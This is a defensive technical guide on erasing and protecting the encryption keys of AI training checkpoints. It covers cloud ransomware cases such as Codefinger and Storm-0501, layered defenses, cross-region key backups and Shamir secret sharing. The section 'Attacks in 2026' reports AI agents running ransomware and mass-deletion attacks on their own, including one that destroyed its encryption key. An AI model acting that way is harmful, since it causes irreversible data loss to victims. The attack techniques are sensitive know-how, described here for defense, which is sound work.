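The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls deliberate crypto-shredding cryptographic erase. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is its current guidance on making stored data infeasible to recover. The September 2025 edition replaced one from 2014. According to NIST (2025), the revision expands the types of keys that organizations may use for cryptographic erase, adds guidelines for sanitizing the keys themselves, and clarifies when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable. A KEK in a cloud provider's KMS may well count as externally managed, so a developer who has to prove an erasure should check the guide's conditions before relying on one.

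Google Cloud presents destroying a key version as a way to crypto-shred data. This usually erases too much when the goal is to remove a single checkpoint, because one version may have wrapped the data keys of every checkpoint saved between two rotations. How to erase one checkpoint and keep the others depends on which keys they share.

| Key arrangement | What to destroy | What to do for the neighbors first |
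|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint has its own KEK | The KEK | Nothing |
| It has its own data key, but shares a KEK | Every copy of its data key, wrapped or readable | Nothing |
| The same, but some wrapped copies may be out of reach | The shared KEK | Re-wrap and test all their data keys |
| It shares a data key | Every copy of the shared data key | Re-encrypt their files under new data keys |

Deleting one wrapped data key doesn't affect the other checkpoints under the same KEK, but it is hard to delete every copy. The key is a small file that may also exist in backups, in old file versions and at other sites. While the KEK exists, any surviving copy can unlock the checkpoint. If the team can't account for every copy, it has to move the other checkpoints to a new KEK and destroy the old one. In Lablup's series, that would mean re-wrapping 522 data keys and running all the tests described above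 to erase one checkpoint.

Erasing a single checkpoint takes much more work when it shares a data key with others. A job that saves every 33 minutes and reuses each data key for six hours puts about 11 checkpoints under one key. If each is 14 TB, erasing one means re-encrypting 140 TB to keep the other ten. A developer who expects to erase a particular checkpoint should give it its own key-encryption key (KEK) from the start.

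Erasing one checkpoint, even perfectly, may not erase the model, because the next checkpoint in the same run, saved half an hour later, contains nearly the same weights. Erasing a single checkpoint makes sense when it is the only copy of a distinct model, such as a version trained further on one customer's data. To erase a model produced by a long run, the developer has to destroy the keys to every checkpoint similar enough to replace it, and to every checkpoint from which the developer could repeat the rest of the training with little compute.

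## Stop and reverse malicious key deletion and re-encryption

An intruder can erase a checkpoint the same way its developer can, by destroying the key. A KMS carries out any deletion request from a login with enough permission, and attackers usually have one. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026), a security company's review of recent attacks, found misused accounts in every case where attackers got past a cloud environment's perimeter.

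### Three ways to take a checkpoint away

An intruder can destroy the KEK, encrypt the files again under a different key, or change permissions so that the developer can't use an intact KEK.

| Act | Authority it takes | Can the developer recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the KEK | Permission to delete the KEK or its imported key material | Yes, during the waiting period, if the developer can still cancel; afterwards only in the few cases where saved key bits are enough |
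| Re-encrypting the files | Permission to read and write files | Yes, from an older version or a separate copy; otherwise only with the attacker's key |
| Changing permissions | Permission to edit the key's policy or assign roles | Yes, once a higher administrator or the provider restores access |

Re-encrypting files takes the least authority. Every training job has permission to read old checkpoints and write new ones, which is all an intruder who steals the job's login needs. The developer's own encryption doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can encrypt the encrypted files again. The KEK still works, but it can only help remove the developer's layer. Overwriting only the wrapped data keys would cause the same loss, so those small files need at least as much protection as the large ones.

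An intruder can change permissions within minutes. Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2949, which took over employees' cloud accounts by deceiving the employees. One victim had the Owner role over an Azure Key Vault. According to Specops Software, which sells password security products, the attackers needed four minutes to change who could use the vault and copy dozens of secrets from it. They wanted to steal data, but the same authority would have let them lock everyone else out. A lockout causes permanent loss only if the intruder has also scheduled the KEK's destruction and the developer can't regain access before the waiting period ends.

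### Codefinger and the key that AWS never had

Since 2014, customers of S3, AWS's storage service, have been able to send their own encryption key along with a file. S3 encrypts the file, discards the key and can decrypt the file only if the customer sends the same key again. Mogull (2026), in *AWS Ends SSE-C Encryption, and a Ransomware Vector*, explains that AWS introduced this option before customers had another way to control encryption inside AWS, and few customers use it today.

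The security company Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025) describes a criminal group, which it named Codefinger, that used stolen or publicly exposed AWS credentials with permission to read and write files. The group had S3 re-encrypt the victims' files under 256-bit keys that only the group kept. It then set the files to expire within seven days and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. AWS logged only a fingerprint of each key, which is not enough to reconstruct it.

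According to Mogull, this method suited attackers because it required no KMS permissions and AWS never held the key, so there was no seven-day waiting period in which someone could save it. Mogull adds that deleting a KMS key attracts attention, while re-encrypting files was unlikely to set off an alarm unless the victim was watching for unusually large numbers of writes.

Halcyon knew of no way to recover the data without paying. However, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore points out in *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning. This setting keeps the old version of a file when someone overwrites it. Versioning isn't enough if the stolen login can also delete old versions, and Mogull lists that deletion as one of the attack's steps.

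It is hard to know how common these attacks were. Halcyon had seen two since the beginning of December 2024, according to The Record's *‘Codefinger’ hackers encrypting Amazon cloud storage buckets*, and Mogull calls the technique uncommon. AWS must have seen more, since its *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* mentions an increase in malicious re-encryption and automatic defenses that had stopped a high percentage of attempts, though it gives no count. AWS also warns that it can't reliably distinguish an attacker from a customer when both use valid credentials.

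#### AWS's new default

AWS has since made this attack harder. In November 2025 it added a bucket setting that blocks customer-provided keys (*Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types*, 2025). In April 2026 it turned the block on by default for new buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way (*Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026). When the block is on, an attacker whose login can only read and write files, as Codefinger's could, can no longer re-encrypt the bucket's files with their own key.

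AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* shows where the block is missing or weak:

- If an account already had any file under a customer-provided key, AWS left all its existing buckets unchanged. One forgotten test file is enough for this, and so is a file that an earlier attacker re-encrypted.
- New buckets in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates don't have the block by default.
- Anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn customer-provided keys back on.

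A team should therefore check its buckets instead of assuming that the default covers them. It can also forbid customer-provided keys for its whole organization, so that changing one bucket's settings doesn't re-enable them. Halcyon notes that all the major cloud providers have similar features, so teams on other clouds need to check too.

### Storm-0501 and the key that its victim could get back

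In August 2025, Microsoft described an attack on a large company by Storm-0501, an extortion group. The intruders found a program's account that had the highest administrative role but no second login factor. They used it to make themselves owners of all the company's Azure subscriptions, which group a customer's resources.

After copying the company's data, the intruders deleted snapshots, backups and storage accounts. Some deletions failed because of resource locks and immutability policies, which stop anyone from deleting or overwriting the files they cover. The intruders removed several of these locks and policies and kept deleting. Azure administrators can remove an immutability policy until someone locks the policy itself, which may explain why the intruders could remove only some of them.

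The intruders created a new Key Vault and key in the company's own Azure environment and used the key to encrypt the storage they couldn't delete. Azure still decrypted the files for any user with the right permissions, so the intruders deleted the key. Microsoft points out that soft delete keeps such a key recoverable for 90 days by default, which defeats this kind of ransomware.

Storm-0501 left its key where the victim could restore it, whereas Codefinger kept its keys to itself. The 90-day recovery period is dependable only with purge protection, which Recorded Future recommends for every key that encrypts storage. It also recommends a policy that lets storage accounts use keys only from approved vaults. This policy would have hindered Storm-0501 because its key was in a new vault.

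### Attacks that have happened and attacks that researchers have modeled

Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware*, published in November 2025, describes five ways to hold S3 files to ransom. Attackers have used two of them.

| Variant | Who has the key | Seen in a real attack? |
|---|---|---|
| KEK in the attacker's AWS account, with its deletion scheduled | AWS, until the waiting period ends | No, but researchers demonstrated it in 2019 |
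| Customer-provided key | The attacker | Yes, by Codefinger |
| Copying the files and then deleting them | There is no key | Yes, by a group called Bling Libra |
| KEK with key material that the attacker imported | The attacker, and AWS for a short time | No |
| KEK in the attacker's external key store | The attacker | No, but researchers released a demonstration in 2024 |

Trend Micro doubts that anyone will use the scheduled-deletion variant, because it sees a good chance that AWS Support would step in during the seven-day minimum wait and recover the key. This is reasonable, but it depends on the victim noticing the attack and reaching AWS within a week. It also applies only to a KEK in the attacker's account. If an intruder schedules the deletion of the developer's own KEK, the developer can cancel it without asking AWS.

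The variants that use imported key material or an external key store avoid the delay, because AWS either holds the key only briefly or never has it. Trend Micro offers a policy that stops S3 from using either kind of KEK. A developer that imports its own key material can't apply that policy unchanged, but it could allow its storage to use only the KEKs in its own key account. This would also block the scheduled-deletion variant.

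No encryption setting can stop an intruder from deleting files, or from encrypting them on another computer and uploading the results. Only a copy that the intruder can't overwrite or delete protects against every variant in the table.

### Attacks in 2026

An AI agent carried out a ransomware attack in which even the attacker may have lost the key. Clark (2026) describes the attack in *JADEPUFFER*, written for the security company Sysdig, and considers it the first that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records in a database and deleted the originals. It displayed its random encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom could not have recovered the data. Victims of such attacks should not rely on getting the key by paying.

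The same operator returned in July with ENCFORGE, a ransomware program built for AI systems. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that it looks for about 180 file types, including common checkpoint and weight formats. It wraps its encryption key with the attacker's public key, much as a training job can wrap its data keys. ENCFORGE encrypts files on the machine where it runs and cannot reach cloud storage or a KMS, so checkpoints in remote storage are safe from it unless the machine has mounted that storage as a drive.

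Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical fine-tuned business model costs $75,000 to $500,000. A large training run would cost far more. Using 16,384 GPUs for 54 days would cost about $42 million at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour.

ENCFORGE is the closest known case to an attack on an AI developer's checkpoints, but it may not have had a real victim. Clark doesn't name one and mentions text planted for the agent to read, which suggests that the server was a decoy.

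#### A hundred deletions in seven minutes

In early June, the group behind these attacks also deleted much of a Microsoft customer's Azure storage. *Storm-3168*, by Microsoft researchers Weizman and Mudi and their colleagues (2026), describes the attack as driven by AI agents. The intruders used two service principals, which are logins for programs.

The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that the intruders spent almost 16 hours exploring and carried out more than 300 read operations. They then tried to delete over 100 storage accounts in about seven minutes, and mostly succeeded. They also targeted a Key Vault and the locks that protect backups. Several databases survived only because the deletion requests used a version of Azure's interface that didn't support them.

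An on-call engineer can't read an alert, understand it and stop an intruder in seven minutes, so each deletion must be made impossible or reversible before the attack starts. The victim had a much better chance of noticing the intruder during the 16 hours of exploration, so alarms should also cover logins that suddenly list large numbers of resources they don't normally use.

None of these reports describes an attacker destroying the KEK that protects an AI developer's checkpoints. Recorded Future lists key destruction among attackers' methods, but of its three cloud ransomware cases (Codefinger, Bling Libra and Storm-0501), only Storm-0501 deleted a key, and it had created that key itself. The risk to a developer's own KEK is still serious, because an intruder with Storm-0501's level of access could schedule any key it found for deletion.

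### What locked storage and waiting periods can't do

Immutable storage prevents a file from being deleted or overwritten until a date the developer sets. This protects the encrypted checkpoint, and the wrapped data key if the developer locks that file too. It does not protect the KEK, so if someone destroys the KEK, the developer will keep paying to store unreadable files until the lock expires.

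A waiting period before a KEK is deleted only helps people who can cancel the deletion. If the KEK is in the developer's account and the developer still controls that account, they can cancel within minutes. If it is in the attacker's account, as in the scheduled-deletion variant, the attacker can demand payment to cancel the deletion before the seven days run out, and the victim's only other option is to ask the provider to step in.

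The hardest case is when an intruder has taken over the developer's account that holds the KEK. If the developer needs five days to regain control, a 7-day waiting period leaves two days to cancel the deletion, while a 30-day period leaves 25. This is a strong reason to set the AWS policy condition that requires a 30-day waiting period.

### Defenses, in order

#### Keep the KEKs in a separate account

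The KEKs belong in an account that has no training machines, no checkpoint storage and very few users. The training account gets permission to use the KEKs but not to manage them. AWS doesn't accept a request from one account to delete a KEK in another, so an intruder who controls everything in the training account can't delete the KEKs without a login to the key account.

Recorded Future recommends this arrangement for AWS, with key policies that the training job's login can't edit. For Azure, it advises that people who administer the keys should not be able to delete the storage or backups that depend on them. The arrangement gives the team one more account to keep open and include in its dependency records.

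#### Deny deletion from above the account

An administrator of the key account could still delete the KEKs. On AWS, an organization can set rules that its member accounts can't override, and one such rule can deny key deletion to everyone except a single emergency role. The rule should also deny deletion of imported key material. Like the last-use condition, it should still let people disable a KEK. These rules don't apply to the organization's management account, so the KEKs should never be kept there.

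#### Require two people

If deleting a KEK takes two people, a single stolen login isn't enough. For illustration, take five administrators, each with an independent 2% chance of losing their login to an attacker in a given year. The chance that the attacker gets at least one login is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

and the chance of getting at least two is

$$1 - 0.98^5 - 5 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^4 \approx 0.4\%$$

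The benefit disappears if one break-in exposes all the logins. Storm-0501 added its own trusted identity source to the victim's login system, which let it sign in as almost any user, so it could have approved its own requests as a second administrator. Approvers should confirm a deletion with something the login system doesn't control, such as the control keys for Google's dedicated HSMs, described earlier.

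Cancelling a deletion should take only one person.

#### Give training jobs no standing right to delete

A training job needs permission to request and unwrap data keys, read old checkpoints and write new ones, but not to delete files, edit key policies or change a bucket's settings. Many jobs delete old checkpoints to save space, but a separate program with its own login can do that later. Recorded Future advises reserving destructive storage permissions for a few emergency roles that require a second login factor.

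Restricting permissions can stop attackers even after a break-in. Storm-2949 tried to add its own credentials to a service principal so that it could return after losing its stolen accounts, but failed because the account it was using lacked permission.

AWS considers stolen long-term credentials the root cause of Codefinger-style attacks and recommends temporary ones that renew automatically. However, temporary credentials can't renew while the identity service is down, and making them last long enough to outlive an outage also gives a thief longer access.

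#### Version and lock the files

A job that can write files can also overwrite them, so restricting its permissions doesn't stop re-encryption. Versioning makes re-encryption reversible if a lock prevents anyone from deleting the old versions before a set date. Azure Storage has both features, according to Microsoft (2025). For AWS, Recorded Future recommends compliance mode, the stricter of two lock modes, plus a copy in another account where the training job's login can't overwrite or delete anything.

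Locking every checkpoint is expensive. A job that saves 14 TB every 2.23 hours produces about 320 checkpoints in 30 days, which would take up roughly 4,500 TB. Locking one checkpoint a day would take up 420 TB, and the team would then lose at most about a day of training in an attack. The team can lock all the wrapped data keys because they are so small.

Locks also make deliberate erasure harder. Nobody can delete a locked wrapped data key, so the only way to erase its checkpoint before the lock expires is to destroy the KEK, which is easier if no other checkpoint depends on it.

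### If the intruder controls the whole organization

An administrator of the whole organization can undo most of these protections by removing the rule against deletion, taking over the emergency role and changing who has to approve what. Storm-0501 showed how this works in practice. But some protections don't depend on a setting that this administrator can change.

| Protection | Can the organization's top administrator undo it? |
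|---|---|
| Rules against deletion, emergency roles and most approval systems | Yes, at once |
| AWS's minimum of seven days before deleting a KEK | No, but imported key material has no such delay |
| The waiting period of an existing Google key | No |
| Azure purge protection | No |
| Files under AWS's compliance mode | No, except by closing the account that holds them |
| Keys and files outside the organization | No |

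The developer's main protection against this intruder is the waiting periods, because they give it time to regain control. That may require proving to the provider that it owns the account, so it helps to have account numbers, contracts and the provider's emergency contacts on paper. If a week isn't enough, the developer can still recover the keys from copies held in offline escrow, outside the organization's control.

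Irreversible settings also make the developer's own mistakes permanent. A team that accidentally locks 4,500 TB for a year has to pay to store it all that time, so it makes sense to try these settings on a small test bucket first.

The developer can also make such a takeover less likely. The account that Storm-0501 exploited had no second login factor, and the intruders reset its password through the company's office network. Microsoft recommends that top administrators use accounts that exist only in the cloud and already have a second factor registered. Very few people need a top administrator account, and no program should have one without a good reason.

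### The first hour

The person in charge needs an emergency login to the account that holds the keys, and it must work even if the company's normal login system is compromised. The steps below first address mistakes that would make the damage permanent.

1. Forbid restarts, as after any suspected key loss, and clean-up. Unfamiliar keys and vaults must stay, because the files may now depend on them. After an attack like Storm-0501's, an engineer who tidied up by purging the intruder's vault would finish the attack.
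2. Cut off the intruder. Changing passwords isn't enough. The team has to end active sessions, remove credentials that the intruder added and check for new trusted identity sources. If the intruder is using the training job's login, the team should give the job a new one without restarting it, if the software allows this.
3. Cancel every pending key deletion, in every region and account. If enough people are available, someone should do this at the same time as step 2, especially for Google keys with a 24-hour waiting period. AWS and Google leave a rescued KEK disabled, which is useful here because the intruder can't decrypt anything with it. Azure makes a recovered key usable again, so the team should first remove the intruder's access to it.
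4. Stop automatic deletion of files. Codefinger gave its victims' files an expiry date, and that date passes whether or not the intruder still has access. The team should remove any such rule and check that versioning is still on.
5. Contact the provider. If the files now depend on a KEK in the attacker's account, only the provider can prevent its deletion. AWS asks customers to contact its support team immediately if they suspect unauthorized activity.
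6. Preserve the logs by copying them to an account that the intruder never reached. They can't reveal a customer-provided key, but they can show which files the intruder overwrote and when, so the team knows which versions to restore. AWS doesn't log individual file operations unless the customer has turned this on in advance.
7. Enable the KEKs once the intruder is out. Before doing so, the team should compare each key policy with the dependency record and remove any permission that the intruder added. It should also re-import any key material that the intruder deleted. A canary decryption then shows whether each KEK works.
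8. Save the running jobs' state under a new KEK and test the result, as described earlier, but use storage that the intruder never reached. Then discard any cached data keys.

If the team can't safely restart a running job's identity or suspects that the intruder is still on its machines, leaving the job running gives the intruder more time to steal the model, but stopping it may destroy the last good copy. If a locked checkpoint from the previous day exists and its KEK works, the team can stop the job and lose at most about a day of training. Otherwise, it should save the job's state before stopping it and cut the machines off from every network except the path to the new storage.

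## Back up and escrow keys across regions without exposing them

Waiting periods, locks and separate accounts protect a KEK from people who misuse a login, but not from events that destroy the data centers holding it.

### The March 2026 strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged an AWS data center in Bahrain when it landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). AWS soon warned that it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

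AWS builds each region from several availability zones, separate data centers meant to back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because they rely on a second zone in the same region. Later in March, drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again, and Amazon advised customers there to move elsewhere, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026). A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

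On September 15, AWS announced that it can't restore data customers kept only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. The Bahrain region had then been offline for about five months, and AWS promised its next update on it for early 2027. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage exceeded what AWS had designed its regional services to withstand. In a statement quoted by Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

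AWS's announcement covers resources and data "hosted exclusively in this Region" and doesn't mention keys specifically. A KEK normally exists in only one region, and one that existed only in Bahrain fits that description, so it is presumably lost. KEKs in the UAE were more likely to survive, because KMS serves a region as a whole and AWS has written off only one zone there. AWS's *How do I migrate my Security, Identity and Compliance resources* tells customers to decrypt data with the old region's key before moving it, and warns those leaving the UAE to expect more errors. This suggests that KMS in the UAE was still handling at least some requests.

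If a developer had copied its encrypted checkpoints from Bahrain to Frankfurt before the war but left the KEK in Bahrain, the files would have survived but become unreadable after April. The developer would have had about a month after the first strikes to recover the data keys, if KMS in Bahrain still worked. Unwrapping the 523 data keys from Lablup's run would take minutes, while copying its 680 TB of checkpoints over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than six days.

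The rescue briefly exposes the data keys. AWS's ReEncrypt request, which moves a data key from one KEK to another without revealing it, doesn't work between regions, so a program has to unwrap each data key in the old region, hold it in readable form and wrap it again in the new one. A second way to recover the keys, set up before a disaster, is much better.

### What each kind of backup survives

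The table compares six kinds of backup. The third column matters because an intruder, a billing dispute or an administrator's mistake can cut off access to a whole account even when every data center is working.

| Method | Does it survive the loss of a region? | Does it survive the loss of the cloud account? | Who else might be able to decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-region replica key | Yes | No | Anyone whom the replica's own policy allows |
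| AWS CloudHSM backup | Yes, if someone has copied it to another region | No | Anyone who can restore it and log in to the HSM |
| Azure Managed HSM security domain and key backup | Yes, if copies of both are elsewhere | Possibly, if copies of both are outside the account | A quorum of card or key holders with access to the backup |
| HSM vendor's backup device | Yes, if it is elsewhere | Yes | Anyone with the device and its credentials |
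| Offline copy of imported key material | Not for an ordinary symmetric KEK at AWS | Not for a symmetric KEK at AWS | Anyone who obtains the copy |
| Data key wrapped under a second, independent KEK | Yes, if the second KEK is elsewhere | Yes, if the second KEK is in another account | Anyone who can use the second KEK |

The offline copy is the worst option, even though it may look the most cautious, because nobody can rebuild a symmetric AWS KEK from its saved key material.

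### Replica keys

A multi-region key is an AWS KEK that exists in several regions with the same key material and key ID. One of these keys is the primary, and the others are replicas. A job can wrap a data key in Frankfurt and unwrap it in Ireland without contacting Frankfurt. This works because, according to AWS's *UpdatePrimaryRegion*, the keys also share their other metadata, unlike two ordinary KEKs with the same key material.

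A team can't convert an existing KEK into a multi-region key, so it has to create a new one and re-wrap its old data keys. AWS doesn't support multi-region KEKs in external key stores or CloudHSM clusters. If the team imported the key material, it has to import the same material into each replica, because AWS copies only material that it generated. A replica without its material is unusable, and the team may not discover this until it needs the replica.

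Replica keys help most when the developer encrypts checkpoints on its own machines, as described at the start. If S3 encrypts them instead, it treats a multi-region key like a single-region key. When S3 copies a file to another region, it re-wraps the file's data key under a KEK in that region, so the copy doesn't depend on the original region.

#### After the primary's region is gone

A replica keeps encrypting and decrypting when its primary is disabled or unreachable, but only a primary can be replicated or have its key material rotated. According to AWS's *Change the primary key in a set of multi-Region keys*, a replica can take over as primary only if both it and the current primary are enabled. If the primary's region has been destroyed, the transfer presumably fails, and the team can't make any more replicas. A team that started with one replica would then have only one copy of the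 KEK. To avoid relying on that copy, a team should either keep two replicas from the start or promptly wrap its data keys under a new KEK after the loss.

The team must also be able to sign in. AWS warns that its general sign-in address, which many companies use, leads to N. Virginia, and recommends setting up addresses in other regions in advance.

#### How replicas help a thief

AWS's *Security considerations for multi-Region keys* advises customers to use these keys only when they need them, because with an ordinary KEK, only one key in one region can decrypt each ciphertext. Each replica also has its own key policy, and AWS doesn't synchronize the policies. If a team removes a thief's permission from the primary, the thief may still be able to decrypt with a replica. Disabling the primary doesn't disable the replicas either, so the team's emergency instructions should list every region.

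The permission to create replicas is dangerous too. AWS's *Controlling access to multi-Region keys* warns that anyone who can replicate a key can also create the new copy's policy. An intruder could create a replica in a region where the team has no alarms, with a policy that lets them decrypt. AWS logs the replication in both regions, so an alarm in the primary key's region can detect it. A policy condition can also restrict replication to a short list of regions. AWS doesn't allow replication into a different account, which limits intruders but also means that replicas can't protect a developer who loses the account.

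#### Deleting replicas and primaries

Different rules apply to the two kinds of key:

- An administrator can schedule the deletion of a replica at any time, whatever state the other keys are in. The others keep working.
- If someone deletes a replica by mistake, an administrator can recreate it by replicating the same primary into the same region. The new replica of an imported key starts out empty, so the team must import the material again.
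- While a primary scheduled for deletion waits for its last replica to go, as described earlier, AWS lists it as pending replica deletion.
- To delete a primary but keep its replicas, an administrator first transfers the primary role to one of them.

An accidentally deleted replica is therefore easy to replace while the primary exists. The team should still set an alarm for such deletions, because until someone replaces the replica, the team has one fewer copy than it thinks.

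### HSM backups

AWS makes an encrypted backup of each CloudHSM cluster every day. For critical work, it recommends at least three HSMs across two or more availability zones. This protects against the failure of one zone but not against what happened in Bahrain.

The backups are hard to misuse. The HSM encrypts its data before sending it out, and AWS has no key to decrypt it. According to an older answer on AWS re:Post, the company's customer forum, customers can restore the backups only to authentic HSMs in their own AWS account. A thief who copied a backup file would still need to control the account and log in to the restored HSM.

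To survive the loss of a region, the team has to copy a backup to another region and create a new cluster from it. The new cluster contains the users and keys that existed at the time of the backup. After that, AWS leaves it to the customer to keep the two clusters in step:

- If the team creates a KEK later, it must copy that key to the second cluster itself. This works only between clusters that come from the same backup, because only they share the internal secret (a masking key) that protects keys in transit.
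- A key can be copied only to the same user, so the team has to create any new users on both clusters.
- Changing a password on one cluster doesn't change it on the other. A restored backup presumably accepts the passwords from the day of the backup, so a former administrator's old password may work again.

An intruder with enough access can delete the backups, but AWS lets the team restore them for seven days. AWS tells customers who want to erase a key permanently to delete it from the HSM and then delete all existing backups. If other KEKs share the cluster, the team should then make a new backup of those before relying on the cluster again.

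Securosys, a Swiss HSM maker that also rents out HSMs, makes daily backups for some of its services, keeps them for 10 days and can restore them only to the same HSM cluster. These backups can undo a mistake that someone notices within 10 days, but they may not help if the cluster is gone.

#### Azure's security domain

Azure Managed HSM lets customers control key recovery. When they activate the service, they supply at least three public keys and choose how many of the matching private keys recovery will require. Azure then produces an encrypted file called the security domain, which only that number of private keys can unlock. After a disaster, the customer creates a new Managed HSM, uses the required private keys to load the security domain, and restores a backup of the HSM's keys.

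Recovery requires both the key backup, which contains the KEKs, and the security domain, a file containing the secrets a new HSM needs to read that backup. Microsoft can't replace a lost security domain or unlock it without the quorum.

#### Backup devices and cards

A developer with its own HSMs can buy a backup device from the same vendor and keep it in another country. With Thales' Luna HSMs, the backup device must share a domain with the source, which is a secret that restricts which devices can exchange keys. According to Thales' *Backup and Restore*, the person making or restoring a backup also needs the right credentials on the backup device. Thales' *Cluster Backup and Restore* describes a restore that requires two credentials, one for the backup and one for the destination, each of which is either a password or a physical key.

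It makes sense to store the device and the credentials in different places, so that a burglar can't get both at once. But recovery then fails if either is lost. With a 5% chance of losing each, the chance of failure is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Keeping two interchangeable devices and two sets of credentials, in four places, reduces it to about 0.5%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05^2)^2 \approx 0.5\%$$

If a thief has a 2% chance of robbing each place, the chance of getting at least one device and one set of credentials rises from 0.04% to 0.16%.

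### Wrapping each data key twice

With double wrapping, the job stores two wrapped copies of each data key, one under KEK A and one under KEK B. Either KEK alone is enough to open the checkpoint. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the chances of losing each KEK, and $t_A$ and $t_B$ the chances that a thief gets to use each, then with independent events

$$P(\text{loss}) = q_A q_B$$

$$P(\text{theft}) = 1 - (1-t_A)(1-t_B) \approx t_A + t_B$$

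The chance of losing both KEKs is the product of the chances of losing each one, so if each has a 0.1% chance of loss, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Adding KEK B also raises the chance of theft by roughly $t_B$, so the team should make KEK B as hard to use as possible.

The job never has to decrypt with KEK B, so its login needs permission only to encrypt with it. A thief who steals that login can still use KEK A but can't decrypt anything with KEK B. Since the team decrypts with KEK B only after a disaster or in a test, it can keep the key in a separate account, in another region or at another provider, and remove everyone's routine permission to decrypt with it.

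The best time to make the second copy is during the save, while the job already holds the readable data key. Adding it later requires unwrapping the data key again, with the exposure described above. The job should store both wrapped copies at every site that holds the files. If the copy wrapped under KEK B had been stored only in Bahrain, it would have disappeared along with KEK A.

#### An offline recovery key

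The team can also take KEK B off the network completely. It generates a key pair, gives the job the public key and locks the private key in a safe. The job wraps every data key under the public key, and no online system can unwrap them. The same private key can unwrap the data keys for all future checkpoints, so the team doesn't have to open the safe for each new one. The key in the safe also survives if the team loses its cloud account or the provider fails.

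If an intruder replaces the public key with their own, the job will keep saving checkpoints without an error, but only the intruder will be able to unwrap the new data keys. Before each save, the job should compare the public key's fingerprint (a hash) with a value built into its software and refuse a key that doesn't match. A monitoring program outside the training account should make the same comparison.

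The key pair also has to last for years, so RSA alone is a poor choice for the reasons given earlier. A team can combine an older method with a post-quantum one, such as the US standard ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both.

The team still has to store the private key somewhere, and the tradeoff between loss and theft described earlier applies to it too.

### Splitting a key with a polynomial

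Shamir's 1979 method splits a key into $n$ shares so that any $k$ of them recover it and fewer than $k$ reveal nothing about it. It works because two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and $k$ determine a polynomial of degree $k-1$.

To split a secret number $s$, a program picks a prime $p$ larger than any possible secret and chooses random coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}$ below $p$. It then computes

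$$f(x) = s + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p$$

where "mod $p$" means taking the remainder after division by $p$. Holder 1 gets $f(1)$, holder 2 gets $f(2)$, and so on. The secret is $f(0)$, which nobody gets.

Take a 3-of-5 split with $p = 31$, the secret $s = 7$, and random coefficients 12 and 5:

$$f(x) = 7 + 12x + 5x^2 \pmod{31}$$

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
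| 1 | 7 + 12 + 5 = 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 7 + 24 + 20 = 51 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 + 36 + 45 = 88 | 26 |
| 4 | 7 + 48 + 80 = 135 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 + 60 + 125 = 192 | 6 |

Any three holders can work out the secret. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula that finds $f(0)$ from three points on a parabola is especially simple:

$$s = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 72 - 60 + 26 = 38 \equiv 7 \pmod{31}$$

Other groups of three use the same method with different multipliers.

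Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire. They can calculate $72 - 60 = 12$, so they know that the secret is $12 + f(3)$. But holder 3's share could be any number from 0 to 30, and each value gives a different secret. All 31 secrets remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the conspirators have, even if they use a quantum computer.

Real keys need a much larger prime. A prime slightly above $2^{256}$ lets the method split a 256-bit key into shares of about 32 bytes each, short enough to print on a card.

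The method doesn't detect errors. If holder 3 misreads 26 as 25, the formula gives 6 instead of 7. The program that combines the shares therefore needs a separate check, such as a stored hash of the correct key.

### Comparing the schemes

Suppose that over some period each share has an independent 5% chance of loss, $\ell$, and a 2% chance of theft, $t$. The key is lost when fewer than $k$ shares remain, and stolen when a thief has at least $k$:

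$$P(\text{loss}) = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\,\ell^{\,i}(1-\ell)^{n-i}$$

$$P(\text{theft}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\,t^{\,i}(1-t)^{n-i}$$

| Scheme | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 2% |
| Three full copies | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-3 split | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 split | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 split | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 4-of-7 split | 0.019% | 0.0005% |

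Three full copies and the 3-of-3 split involve the same tradeoff as the safe deposit boxes described earlier. Compared with the single copy, the 3-of-5 split lowers the risk of loss by a factor of about 40 and the risk of theft by a factor of over 200. A 4-of-7 split is safer than the 3-of-3 split against both loss and theft, but the team has to find seven reliable holders and bring four of them together in an emergency.

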